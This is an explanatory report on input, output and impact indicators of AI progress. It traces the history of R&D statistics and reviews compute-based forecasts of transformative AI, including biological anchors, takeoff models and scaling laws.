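# Input, Output and Impact Indicators of AI Progress

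## The three kinds of indicator and how they are linked

Indicators of AI progress are statistics that researchers, companies and governments use to judge how fast AI is advancing and how soon it might change the economy. An input indicator measures the resources that go into AI development, such as computing power, money, researchers or data. An output indicator measures what AI systems can do. An impact indicator measures AI's effects in the world, such as adoption, revenue, productivity and jobs. (Economists also use "output" for what an economy produces, but here that is called production or GDP, and "output" refers only to what AI systems can do.) The three kinds of indicator often move at different rates. In 2026 the computing power behind the largest models was still growing several-fold a year and capability scores were climbing steadily, while productivity statistics showed no change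 from their recent trend. Forecasters draw very different conclusions from the same figures.

Among the inputs, training compute gets the most attention. It is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models, the most capable at any date, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both are casually called "compute", but they can grow at different rates because a developer can use a larger share of the available chips for one training run or let the run go on for longer. Investment is measured in dollars. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capital expenditures of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers,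 at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Measures of talent include headcounts and vacancies, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The oldest output series are scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to one model after another. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects. When it came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 43 percent right and human experts around 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and later frontier models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the benchmark to distinguish them. Two newer measures are designed to avoid that ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and its record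 score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon were highly correlated until METR's original measurement saturated.

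Impact indicators measure the number of users, customers' payments, production per hour worked, or the number of people in jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve economic series and rates each for signs of an AI-driven transformation. In July 2026 it rated growth in production, in labor productivity and in total factor productivity (the part of growth that neither extra labor nor extra capital accounts for) as neutral. Capital's share of income was one of two series with the top rating, "strong evidence", but it has been rising for decades, and the lab's method counts even the continuation of an old trend as evidence. A few of the twelve are not clearly impact indicators. Electricity generation and the stock of computing equipment can rise because companies are building data centers, before any model in them has done useful work.

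### From inputs to effects

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the links between these quantities as a chain, and their notation is a convenient one. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. For the level of prediction error that OpenAI's GPT-2 reached in 2019, they put the gain at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Researchers raise A by having ideas and testing them, and the testing takes a great deal of hardware. One estimate they cite has only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 going to final training runs, with the other 90 percent going to experiments. Algorithmic efficiency, training compute T and data D then produce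 capability C, and capability produces economic effects Y:

researchers, experiments → A

A, T, D → C

C, deployment, complementary investment → Y

The last line adds steps between C and Y, which the original model connects with a single arrow. Sarma and colleagues give reasons for adding them. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to measurably affect productivity or labor markets. Complementary investment comes between deployment and these effects. It covers everything a firm has to change before it benefits from a new tool, including software, training and the division of work. Cunningham and colleagues let Y stand for either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, and that revenue can grow rapidly while GDP barely changes.

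Outputs and impacts also feed back into inputs. More capable models help researchers raise A, and higher revenue or GDP pays for more T and more experiments. If these feedback loops were strong enough, capability could accelerate with no growth in the number of researchers or chips supplied from outside.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an effect when one cause rises by 1 percent and the other causes stay fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elasticity of capability (C) with respect to training compute (T) is 0.5, and that of production (Y) with respect to capability is 0.2. Then 10 percent more compute raises capability by about 5 percent, which raises production by about 1 percent. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so the elasticity of production with respect to compute is 0.1, and even ten times the compute would raise production by only about 26 percent (10 to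 the power 0.1 is about 1.26). A forecaster who thinks one link is weak can therefore accept every published figure on compute and still expect little growth in production.

Real elasticities of capability need more care than this, because C has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues define C as the exponential of the ECI, and on that definition existing estimates imply an elasticity to training compute of about 6.5, which means that doubling the compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points. If C were the ECI score itself, the same relationship would have an elasticity of about 0.04 for a model at 150 points, and both figures would be correct. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that a bounded measure, such as the percentage of benchmark questions answered correctly, must eventually become insensitive even to exponential differences in compute, whereas an unbounded measure, such as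 a time horizon, need not. Many measures of one kind can be converted into a closely related measure of the other. A claim that compute has "diminishing returns" therefore means little unless it specifies the unit of capability.

### Leading and lagging

The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from the study of business cycles. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes leading, coincident and lagging indexes. Its *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* distinguishes them by whether their turning points have come before, with or after those of aggregate economic activity. The US leading index combines ten series, including weekly hours in manufacturing and new claims for unemployment insurance. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* puts the index's lead at around seven months. That lead is measured only against peaks and troughs in the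 economy, and the same series might move too late to predict a different event.

Chip sales show how this plays out in AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 came before a rush for hardware: by Epoch AI's figures, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, well above the rate since. Relative to the laboratory breakthroughs behind GPT-4, chip sales were a lagging indicator. Relative to the models that developers later trained on those chips, they were a leading one, and they ought to lead any effect of those models on GDP by longer still. (Even that is not quite clean, since the construction of a data center counts toward GDP as it happens.)

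The analogy with business cycles is limited because the event that most long-range AI forecasts are about has never happened. The Conference Board can check its index's seven-month lead against past recessions, but calling an AI series "leading" is a claim about the causal chain that has no track record yet.

### Transformative AI as a target

That event is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave it two definitions. The rough definition is based on effects and covers AI that precipitates a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed definition is based in large part on abilities. For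 instance, an AI system qualifies if it can perform the tasks that made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended. He noted that the Industrial Revolution changed measures of human well-being far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is still far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. The change can be defined more precisely by a growth rate. Open Philanthropy's *Could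 Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, used the term for AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate.

If a laboratory secretly had a system that could do most paid work at the same cost as a human, Karnofsky's detailed definition would already be satisfied, but world production would not have moved. To forecast that event, someone would want compute and research effort as early signs and capability scores as a running check. Productivity statistics would be useless, since they could only confirm the event long afterwards. For someone forecasting 20 percent growth, capability scores are the early sign, company revenue may be another, and productivity is close to the event itself. Timing also varies among economic series. The Stanford lab says it prefers direct measures to "more leading,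 speculative indicators", yet its twelve indicators include the ten-year real interest rate, which should rise as soon as people expect to be much richer, because they will then want a higher return for putting off consumption.

Much of the apparent disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are dating different kinds of indicator. Sarma and colleagues remark that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The wording of the questions must account for some of that 69-year gap, but full automation would come later in any case, because firms have to deploy the machines after laboratories build them.

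### Hard cases

Revenue fits two of the three categories. It is an impact indicator because customers pay for what today's models do for them, and it is also linked to inputs because it helps to buy chips and researchers for the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) tracks it alongside funding, staff and compute spending. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investment finances more of the laboratories' spending than revenue does, so higher sales affect spending largely by changing what investors expect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It seems clearest to treat revenue as an impact indicator and the research budget as an input. Changes in investor sentiment can move that budget even when revenue stays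 the same. Revenue also understates impact, since users appear to value chatbots at much more than they pay for them.

The price of a given level of capability is a ratio that falls when chips get cheaper, algorithms improve, or competition squeezes sellers' margins. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so if the price of some benchmark score fell 10-fold in a year, hardware would explain a factor of about 1.5 and everything else a factor of nearly 7. Estimates of the fall vary enormously. The earlier results in *The Price of Progress* (2025) include declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level, and of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold for two mathematics benchmarks. Such a price is most useful for understanding the link from C to Y, because an ability that costs more than the worker it would replace changes little.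 Karnofsky's detailed definition includes a cost condition for jobs.

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, though forecasters often list it with the inputs. They infer it by comparing the compute that went into models with the capability that came out. It is a residual, much as total factor productivity is in the national accounts, so any mistake about T or C ends up in it. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that run from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model, and they add that public knowledge of training compute has been poor since 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in A. Using it to predict capability can be circular, because it will naturally track capability well if someone has used capability scores to estimate A. To count as a forecast, the estimate of A has to come from earlier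 models than the ones it predicts.

The last case is AI research uplift, meaning how much faster AI research goes because researchers use AI. It is an effect of AI on productivity, and so by definition an impact, but it happens inside the laboratory and raises A. It can be large while the rest of the economy looks the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking it with all three kinds of indicator: evaluations of whether models can do research tasks, surveys of staff, and the shares of research spending that go to people and to computing. The readings so far are hard to interpret. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain from AI at 1.4-fold to 2-fold, while Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives roughly 4-fold. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month in October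 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This last figure measures the cost of an input, so it shows that the researchers use the tools heavily but not how much more research gets done.

### Where the three views part

People who prefer one kind of indicator to another mostly weigh four properties differently. Timeliness is the usual argument for inputs. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so watching construction gives about two years' notice of the computing power, though not of what it will achieve. Capability scores give no such notice, but they react fast. In simulations for Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, researchers could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. The Stanford lab compares one-year moving averages, and the smoothing that reduces noise also delays recognition of a break in the trend.

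Closeness to the target favors impact indicators over input indicators, at least for anyone whose target is economic. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends "high" for robustness and economic impact forecasts "low", but the rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, and they say explicitly that it does not measure predictive accuracy. They also note that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. High capability scores do not guarantee adequate performance on real work either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

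Each kind of indicator can also mislead. Developers want high benchmark scores and can train for them, and their training data may contain the answers by accident. When researchers hid answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing ones 57 percent of the time. Compute is harder to fake, although a legal threshold in FLOP gives developers a reason to stay just under it. No laboratory can rig GDP, but its growth in a given year may have nothing to do with AI.

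Inputs are the least publicly available of the three kinds of indicator. National accounts and many benchmark results are public, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* could only estimate the computing capacity of Google DeepMind, one of the largest laboratories, at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI models for their own research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect some of these figures in confidence, perhaps releasing only industry totals.

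## From research spending surveys to tracking AI

Economists were sorting indicators into inputs and outputs long before anyone tracked AI, and the statisticians who measured science adopted their scheme in the 1960s. These statisticians learned to measure research inputs well, but had much more trouble measuring outputs and showing how the two were related.

The scheme comes from the production function, an equation for how much a firm or country can produce with given amounts of labor, capital and technology. C. W. Cobb and Paul Douglas first formalized it in the late 1920s. If production rises while labor and capital stay the same, the function must have shifted, and economists came to interpret this shift as technical change. Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, traces official science statistics back to this equation. The chain in the previous section,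 from researchers through algorithmic efficiency to capability, is also a series of production functions.

Economists doubted this reading early on. In the 1930s David Weintraub, who directed a US government project on technology and unemployment, found that production in 1935 was 14 percent above its 1920 level, while production per hired worker was 39 percent higher. He warned that the 39 percent rise reflected many things besides better machinery, and that nobody could isolate the effect of technology even in a single plant.

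In 1960 the US National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference on the economics of invention, probably the first at which economists discussed at length whether a production function could describe science. Fritz Machlup divided the subject into the inputs to invention, the inventions and the relationship between the two. Participants criticized almost every available statistic. Simon Kuznets disliked the new US series on research spending because it included development, which he regarded as adjusting existing inventions, and left out independent inventors. B. S. Sanders thought no existing measure was satisfactory even as a crude guide to inventiveness. Jacob Schmookler replied that "much as we might prefer caviar, we had better settle for plain bread", defending patent counts as an imperfect but usable measure.

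The relationship between inputs and inventions was harder still. Zvi Griliches asked whether more input would lead to more invention. Machlup answered that an extravagant increase might yield nothing, and that even after a cut in effort, a fluke could produce what years of expensive work had failed to find. He also described two schools of thought. One held that each invention makes the next easier by adding an idea to combine with the old ones. The other held that invention gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

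### What the Frascati Manual counts

Governments wanted such statistics because science had become expensive. Christopher Freeman, a British economist, argued that a state could support an occasional eminent scientist much as it supports the arts, but that laboratories employing thousands of people had to show they were effective. In 1962 he wrote guidelines for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which national experts adopted at a meeting in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963. Known as the Frascati Manual, they have been the standard for statistics on research and development (R&D) ever since. The manual met little resistance, partly because few countries had any such statistics to defend. The United States was an exception, and *What is Science?* (Godin, 2007) describes a directory of about 300 industrial laboratories that the US National Research Council published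 as early as 1920.

The current edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. An activity must meet all five criteria: it must be novel (aimed at new findings), creative (based on original concepts or hypotheses), uncertain in its outcome, cost or duration, systematic (planned and budgeted), and transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers can use the results. For a business, a finding has to be new to the whole industry, so copying or reverse engineering a competitor's product does not qualify. Investigating a new way to measure temperature is R&D, but keeping daily temperature records is not, and neither is routine data processing. By the same reasoning, experiments on a new training method would be R&D, while running a finished chatbot for customers would not,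 even if both used the same chips.

Statisticians record the money spent and the people employed on whatever passes the test. Their main aggregate is gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD), the sum of what businesses, governments, universities and private non-profit organizations spend on research they carry out themselves within the country. The OECD recommends asking those who perform the research instead of those who fund it, since a grant can pass through several organizations before it reaches the one that does the research. To compare countries of different sizes, statisticians divide GERD by GDP and call the ratio R&D intensity.

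The definition has known biases. Because it requires work to be systematic, surveys have covered large laboratories better than small firms. More than two-thirds of R&D spending still goes to development, the composition that Kuznets objected to. Since the 2008 revision of the international rules for national accounts, statisticians have treated R&D spending as investment, which counts toward GDP. A country that spends more on research therefore records some extra GDP before the research has achieved anything, as it does when it builds a data center.

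### Why official statistics stayed with inputs

Science statisticians call papers, patents and inventions "output". This report calls them "research results" to distinguish them from what AI systems can do. Freeman wanted to measure them from the start, but he conceded in his first edition that no method was ready to become a standard. In 1969 he told UNESCO that more systematic statistics might be possible in a decade or two. He thought partial measures would be useful in the meantime, just as national income figures are useful even though they leave out work that is hard to count.

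The OECD was still explaining the omission in 2015, when it wrote in paragraph 1.17 of the manual that research results are difficult to identify and measure, may take a long time to appear, and may appear in other places and for people other than those who did the research. Results also depend on complementary inputs, so they cannot be attributed to the research alone. These are good reasons, but Godin adds that official statisticians favored the R&D survey because it was their own, while data on results came from patent offices and other sources they did not control. When the OECD considered new indicators in 1978, its staff proposed keeping to the ones users requested most often, which were inputs, in order to publish faster.

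The United States began reporting on both the inputs and the results of research before the OECD did. *Science Indicators 1972*, which the National Science Board published in 1973, was the first in a regular series of these reports. It described inputs as going into research activities and results as coming out. The OECD followed with a conference in 1980 and then manuals on payments for technology (1990), innovation (1992) and patents (1994).

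Each of the new measures is incomplete. Patent counts miss the many innovations that are never patented. Payments for licenses and know-how leave out technology transferred without payment. Publication counts measure university research better than company research, because companies often keep their findings secret, and they don't show whether anyone has used the findings.

Innovation surveys, which follow the OECD's Oslo Manual of 1992, ask firms about their new products and processes. National statisticians accepted these surveys much more readily than patent counts, in Godin's view because they could run the surveys themselves. Innovation is also closer to what governments wanted from science. But the manual's first edition covered only technological innovation, and the surveys rely on firms to judge what is new. They also have no common scale for comparing a new drug with a slightly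 better detergent.

### Rising inputs without rising results

The best-known divergence between the two sides is the one that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured. They define research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of total factor productivity ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is US investment in research and other intellectual property, divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. It has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying these two factors gives the main result, that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

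The aggregate could mislead, because research on each product might be as productive as ever if the additional researchers were all working on new kinds of product. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 percent a year. In company data, which they consider less reliable, research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms. The evidence favors Machlup's second school, at least for the technologies they studied.

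The result seems stronger or weaker depending on the unit used to count ideas. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If they had counted the transistors added to a chip per researcher, they would have found an enormous increase. Choosing a unit for AI capability raises the same difficulty.

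The chip example is still a useful warning for anyone who tracks AI by a single kind of indicator. Chip density rose steadily, but this depended on an ever larger research effort. Someone who tracked only density would have missed that dependence, while someone who tracked only the number of researchers would have expected chips to improve faster and faster. A steady rise in AI capability scores could likewise depend on fast growth in compute, and might slow if that growth stopped.

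The other famous divergence is between countries. In *The Swedish Paradox*, Ejermo and Kander (2006) write that economists have used that name for three claims: that Sweden, for a country that spends so much on research, makes few high-technology products, exports few of them, and gets little economic growth. Swedish businesses spent 3.3 percent of GDP on R&D in 2001, against an OECD average of 1.5 percent. Between 1970 and 2003, Sweden fell from fourth to fifteenth among OECD countries in GDP per person.

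The claim about growth is the weakest. Ejermo and Kander point out that starting in 1970 makes Sweden's growth look worse, because Sweden was then well ahead of the average. From 1994 it mostly grew faster than other OECD countries, and by 2004 it had nearly caught up again. Research spending is also hard to compare between countries. In the mid-1990s about half of Swedish business R&D took place in four multinational companies, which could develop a product in Sweden and make it abroad. More fundamentally, Ejermo and Kander see little reason to expect growth in proportion to research. Invention, commercialization and production come between the two, and a country can do badly at any of these stages or borrow from the rest of the world.

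The narrower claims have held up better. Swedish exports of high-technology goods were still low for the country's research intensity, though they were catching up. In *Trends in R&D, innovation and productivity in Sweden 1985-2002* (2006), the same two economists found that patents per unit of R&D had fallen in every sector over the period. In *The paradox of high R&D input and low innovation output* (2008), Bitard, Edquist and colleagues concluded from newer data that the paradox persisted.

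In the European version of the paradox, the European Union leads the world in top-level science but fails to turn it into innovations. In *The relationships between science, technologies and their industrial exploitation*, Dosi (2006) rejects the claim that Europe leads in science and finds weaknesses in both its research system and its industry. If he is right, there is no paradox, and policies that merely connect universities with companies would address the wrong problem.

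None of these figures shows what happens between the spending and the results. Godin's main criticism of the scheme is that it leaves research itself a "black box", a complaint the US General Accounting Office had made about *Science Indicators* in 1979. He also doubts that the official version was real accounting. No national statistics office has built a ratio of results to inputs, and the one ratio in common use, GERD to GDP, measures effort rather than efficiency. In his view, the language of inputs and outputs mostly helped governments present science policy as rational. That seems fair to the official compendiums but less fair to economists such as Bloom and colleagues, who did divide outputs by inputs and learned something from it.

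### The same scheme applied to AI

The closest AI equivalent of *Science Indicators* is an annual compendium from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters, which do not correspond exactly to the three kinds of indicator. The table sorts their contents and the main series from Epoch AI by kind.

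| Kind | Stanford HAI, by chapter | Epoch AI | Older science statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Compute, data centers, energy, researchers (1); investment (4); new PhDs (7) | Training compute, chip sales, company spending and staff | GERD, R&D personnel |
| Research results | Notable models, publications, patents (1) | Notable models | Publications, patents, innovation surveys |
| Output | Benchmark scores (2); safety benchmarks (3); tests in science and medicine (5, 6) | Epoch Capabilities Index, benchmark scores | No direct equivalent |
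| Impact | Adoption, productivity, jobs (4); incidents (3); use in clinics and schools (6, 7) | Company revenue | Productivity, high-technology exports |
| None of these | Laws and strategies (8); public opinion (9) | | |

The first chapter, which Stanford HAI describes as covering the research pipeline and its inputs, includes publications and patents alongside computing power. This placement is reasonable because a published idea can raise algorithmic efficiency in someone else's next model, but it does not show what any existing model can do. China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, while the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 to China's 35, so country rankings depend heavily on which research results are counted.

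Stanford HAI takes its data on notable models and their training compute from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two trackers on these figures is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or frequent citation.

AI tracking may have its own Swedish paradox. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, but it ranks only 24th in the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3 percent. In Singapore, the share is 61 percent. Ejermo and Kander's questions about Sweden apply here before this can be called a failure. The first is whether the benefits arise where the inputs are, since American data centers serve customers all over the world.

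Nobody can directly test a country's stock of knowledge, so older science statistics lacked such a measure. Researchers can, however, run a trained model on the same tasks as its competitors, as often as they like. Stanford HAI reports that success rose from 12 percent to about 66 percent on OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a real computer. Such tests avoid most of the difficulties in paragraph 1.17, because their results are easy to identify, available as soon as the model is, and attributable to a particular developer's model. Impact indicators for AI still face all of those difficulties.

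Inputs are harder to measure for AI than they were for science. Government statisticians could survey laboratories about their spending, but AI companies publish less and less. Developers did not release the training code for 81 of the 102 notable 2025 models that Epoch AI classified, and several leading developers no longer disclose the size of their models or datasets. Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware used and how long it ran, or by counting the operations that a model of known design would need. When it can do neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores. Using such an estimate to predict capability is circular in the same way as using effective compute.

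Because a benchmark tests the finished model, it also reveals little about how the developer's research went or how much of it AI did. The Frascati definition of R&D is starting to look dated on AI's role in research. The OECD holds that creativity in R&D requires a human contribution and that every R&D project needs a researcher. Under a strict reading, a project that AI models carried out entirely on their own would not count as R&D, however much computing power it used. Even where people remain in charge, counts of research personnel will understate the effort as laboratories hand more of the work to AI.

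## The case for forecasting from compute

The best-known long-range forecasts of transformative AI start from computing power, even though inputs are getting harder to measure. Forecasters can't directly say when a developer will have a system that does most human work, but they can try to estimate how much computation it would take to train one, and then when a developer could afford it. The amount required is very uncertain. When a developer could afford a given amount is less uncertain, because that depends on spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, which have all followed fairly steady trends.

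### Building a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) set the pattern for later work. She asked when a single project might be able to afford to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. She expressed the training requirement as the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, so later algorithmic progress counts as extra effective compute.

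To estimate the requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. She called the several defensible answers biological anchors. The table follows a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. In the table, "horizon" means how much data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse, measured by how long a human would take to absorb that data.

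| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
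| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She also projected what a developer could afford from 2025 onward. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these estimates gave a probability of about 8 percent for transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

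The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute is assumed to grow, as the medium-horizon anchor shows. That anchor is 9.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Cotra's three trends add up to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would put the date in the mid-2040s. Recently, training compute has grown 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2.5-fold. Together these add 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, which would put the date at about 2031. This calculation ignores algorithmic gains before 2023 and the ceilings that Cotra put on each trend. At the faster rate, the evolution anchor comes only six years later, although it requires three million times as much computation.

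Much of the appeal of forecasting from compute is that, while compute grows this quickly, even an enormous disagreement about how much compute an AI capability requires becomes a modest disagreement about when it will arrive. If growth slows before anyone reaches the required amount, the same disagreement becomes one of decades.

Defenders of the framework do not claim that it is very precise. Holden Karnofsky titled his defense *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one giant model is a brute-force way to get transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper bound, and a cleverer method might arrive sooner. One reviewer of Cotra's draft likened its approach to using a climate model rather than extrapolating a temperature chart. The reviewer added that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use the framework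 by entering a higher requirement and a trend for data collection. They can, but their forecast would no longer rest mainly on the compute figures that make the method attractive.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked a different question: once AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, how long until it could automate all of them? He split effective compute into factors whose growth rates simply add:

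effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20 percent automation, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible to him. At half an order of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes 8 years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raised this to 12 years, and letting partly capable AI speed up research and economic growth cut it to 5. When he sampled all the uncertain inputs, the median was about 3 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. So the feedback from AI to research affects his result more than most of the hardware details do. Because the model leaves out deployment delays, it forecasts what AI could do rather than when GDP would reflect it.

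In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made his forecast by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute, which combines training compute with gains from better algorithms. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training compute rose 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and algorithms added one or two orders of magnitude. He compared the change in ability to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. Both trends were running at about half an order of magnitude a year, so he expected effective compute to rise another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 and ability to jump by the same amount again. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning tools, reasoning steps and other changes that let people use abilities a model already has. The argument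 is easy to follow, but it measures ability by analogy with schoolchildren, and equal increases in compute may not keep producing gains that seem equal.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) embeds the same reasoning in a model of the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises production, which pays for more investment. The middle link is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

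share of tasks automated = f + (1 − f) × (log C − log T + G) / G

Here C is the effective compute available for the largest model, T is the amount that would automate all tasks, f is the share of tasks automated at the start, and G is the number of orders of magnitude of compute over which automation happens. Logarithms are to base 10, and the formula applies once C is within G orders of magnitude of T. If G is 4, each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the tasks that remained at the start. The modelers chose this shape because it is easy to work with, and users of the model can change T and G.

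*GATE* also assumes that adjustment costs rise steeply with the speed of investment and that about 30 percent of the hardware stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Even so, in the model, the world should immediately invest $25 trillion in AI, almost a quarter of its annual production. Another Epoch AI publication, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, calls this result dubious. The baseline model assumes a planner who knows exactly what the investment will return, while real investors spend in stages and wait to see whether each stage pays off.

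Sarma and colleagues at RAND assess compute trends separately from the forecasting models built on them. They judge that compute trends carry "genuine predictive signal" because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. They are more critical of the models of Cotra and Davidson, which nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested. They consider the link between brain-sized compute and human-level AI an undemonstrated assumption. The case for watching compute is therefore stronger than the case for any particular forecast date, and it rests on three premises.

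### Capability rises regularly with compute

The best evidence for this premise comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced them for language models in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the most widely used form in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Both exponents are about 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, using ten times as many parameters roughly halves the part of the error due to the model's limited size, and using ten times as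 much data does the same for the part due to limited training data.

Training compute follows from the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that Meta used 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10^26 operations, so the estimate implies that they ran at around 40 percent of their peak, which is realistic for a large cluster.

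Together, the two formulas show that progress from compute alone is regular but requires large increases in compute. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data take a hundred times the compute and halve the error above the floor.

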